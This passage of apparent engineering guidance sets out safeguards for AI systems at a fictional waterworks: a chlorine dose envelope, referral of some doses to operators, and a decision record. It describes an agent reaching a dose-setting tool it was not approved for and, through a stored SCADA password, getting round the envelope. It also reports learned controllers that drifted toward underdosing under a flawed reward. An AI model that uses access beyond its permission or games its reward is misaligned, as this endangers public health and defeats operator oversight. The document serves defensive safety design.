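The range provides almost all of this protection. After an hour, the tank would reach 2.16 mg/L if the dose jumped straight to 2.4, and 2.14 mg/L if the dose rose by 0.1 at a time. The rate limit still reduces the effect of a single bad update and gives operators a visible trend. However, a plant with only a rate limit would have no protection against an agent that kept requesting higher doses.

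The envelope also works if the tank mixes badly, because no water enters the tank with more than 2.4 mg/L. With the unlimited tool, poor mixing would be dangerous, since some water with close to 20 mg/L could reach customers before the analyser detected it.

The waterworks should still take the tool away from the agent, because the default table gives agents no class 3 authority and drafting work orders does not require control of the dose. The envelope is meant to constrain the learned controller and any tool that someone later connects without approval.

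### What the envelope does not prevent

The checker limits the dose an AI system can request, but the amount of chlorine in the water also depends on the flow meter. The PLC multiplies the requested dose by the measured flow to work out how much chlorine to pump. If the meter reads 1,000 cubic metres an hour when the real flow is 500, a permitted request for 2.4 mg/L puts 4.8 mg/L into the water.

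The alarm is much more useful in this case than it was against the agent. The tank would take about 1.8 hours to reach 3 mg/L and another 3.2 hours to reach 4, so operators would have time to find the fault. But if the chlorine analyser reads 1 mg/L too low, the alarm will not sound until the tank is already at 4. A second flow meter and a second analyser would protect the plant better than a narrower envelope.

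Too little chlorine is harder to notice because it may not set off an alarm. US utilities have to keep a detectable amount throughout their pipes (*How Effective is Model Predictive Control in Real-Time Water Quality Regulation?*, 2020), and many states set a stricter minimum. One state rule listed in Pennsylvania DEP's *SDRR by state* requires at least 0.2 mg/L of free chlorine.

The tank formula ignores the chlorine that real water uses up. Suppose the water uses up 1.5 mg/L on the way to the most distant customer. A dose of 2 mg/L leaves 0.5 there, but a dose of 1.6 leaves only 0.1. The learned controller could stay at 1.6 for weeks without breaking a rule, for example because an analyser reads too high. If a storm then washes organic matter into the river and the loss rises to 2.5 mg/L, even the maximum permitted dose of 2.4 leaves nothing. The envelope then prevents the right dose, and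 an operator has to set a higher one by hand.

*Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution* (Monsia, Young and colleagues, 2026) shows how a learned controller can underdose without a faulty sensor. The researchers trained controllers on simulated pipes with five places to inject chlorine. Every five minutes, a controller could choose any injection from 0 to 10,000 mg/L. Two of the training methods produced controllers that injected almost no chlorine (less than 0.01 mg/L).

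Those two controllers scored well on cost, on keeping chlorine within bounds and on spreading it evenly. But their infection-risk score, where lower is better, was 5.16, compared with 3.63 for the best-balanced controller. The researchers attribute the collapse to a noisy combined reward. The reward also left out infection risk, which depends on random contamination events, so training did not directly penalise the controllers for leaving people unprotected. At the fictional plant, the 1.6 mg/L minimum would have prevented the collapse, but not a smaller mistake in the same direction.

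Waterworks also have a financial reason to lower doses. Carollo Engineers (2026) describes a trial in California that is expected to save $80,000 a year on chemicals at one plant that reclaims wastewater, by reducing the safety margin that operators have kept above the legal minimum. Reducing the margin may be justified if the controller predicts changes well. But if a waterworks judges its controller by how much chlorine it saves, it rewards the controller for moving towards the lower limit.

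To catch prolonged underdosing, the engineers should put an analyser at the far end of the pipes and have the PLC return to ordinary dosing if the reading falls below 0.3 mg/L. That reading may lag the dose by hours, so they should also set an alarm to alert an operator whenever the dose stays below 1.8 for an hour.

A simulation could catch some doses that are within limits but wrong for the water. Asia Business Daily's *Maintaining Tap Water Quality with Fewer Chemicals* describes a Korean system in which seven AI models propose an hourly dose of coagulant, a chemical that makes fine particles clump together. A virtual copy of the plant tests each dose before the real plant uses it. The same method might work for chlorine, with readings from a second sensor.

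### How many doses can people approve?

The managers might prefer to have a person approve every dose. The controller updates the dose every five minutes, or 288 times a day. At one minute each, approvals would take 4.8 hours a day, spread over every shift.

One operator on duty could keep up, since the work would take only a fifth of each hour. But nearly identical requests would arrive every five minutes, day and night, and operators would probably soon stop checking them. An operator who was busy elsewhere for ten minutes would also hold up two updates.

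If the checker accepts routine updates and refers 5% to a person, about 14 a day remain. The engineers have to choose those cases in advance, using rules that the controller cannot change. An operator might have to decide when:

- the two chlorine analysers disagree by more than 0.2 mg/L;
- the dose has been at either end of its range for an hour;
- the river water is changing faster than it ever did in the training data.

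During a storm, all 12 updates in an hour might meet one of these conditions. If nobody answers a request within five minutes, it should lapse and the PLC should go back to ordinary dosing.

The 5% is also a guess. At 20%, the operators would get about 58 requests a day, or close to an hour's work. The waterworks can measure the true share during shadow operation by counting how many of the controller's proposals would have needed a person.

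### The decision record

The record states what the managers approved, on what conditions, and what would make them reconsider.

| System | Decision | Conditions | Reasons to stop or review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump predictor | Approve at class 1 | No program acts on its warnings | It misses a failure, or a contractor replaces the sensors |
| Dose controller | Approve in stages, up to class 3 | Engineers show that its technology is at least class II in TR 5469; the checker enforces the envelope; the PLC can dose without it | Sensors disagree, chlorine at the far end falls below 0.3 mg/L, or the supplier changes the model |
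| Operators' assistant | Approve at class 1 and Level 4 | It has no tools, and nobody uses its answers for safety decisions | Operators start to consult it during incidents |
| Work-order agent | Approve at class 2; refuse the dose-setting tool | A supervisor accepts each order; a stop command also cancels waiting requests | It gets a new tool, account or source of text |

The Californian trial is a reasonable model for the dose controller's stages. Over 24 months, its team plans to check the controller's predictions in shadow mode and then move to automatic control under an operator's supervision. The fictional waterworks should include a winter and several storms in its own shadow period, because calm summer water would not test the controller on the hard cases.

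Each entry also needs the model version, the signature of the manager responsible for water quality, and a list of permitted tools. ASD's ACSC recommends restricting agents to approved tools and versions. Under that rule, the agent could not have used the dose-setting tool until somebody added it to the list. CISA advises logging AI under an identity separate from those of ordinary users and machines. With such a log, operators investigating a 20 mg/L dose could see at once that the agent had set it.

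The managers should also write down each assumption and what would happen if it were wrong. If the tank held only 1,000 cubic metres, the alarm would leave 3.6 minutes instead of 7.3, but the envelope would still hold. If 20% of updates, rather than 5%, needed a person, the operators would be busier. Neither error would change which systems the managers approve.

The result depends most on the assumption that no AI system can alter or bypass the envelope. Operators keep a manual route for contamination emergencies, and the 2.4 mg/L maximum does not apply to it. If the agent's server holds an operator's password for the SCADA system, the agent is back in class 4 even without the dose-setting tool, and the tank could again pass 4 mg/L in 14 minutes. The engineers should therefore test this assumption first, by trying to change the limits and the manual dose from each AI system's account while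 the dosing pump is disconnected.
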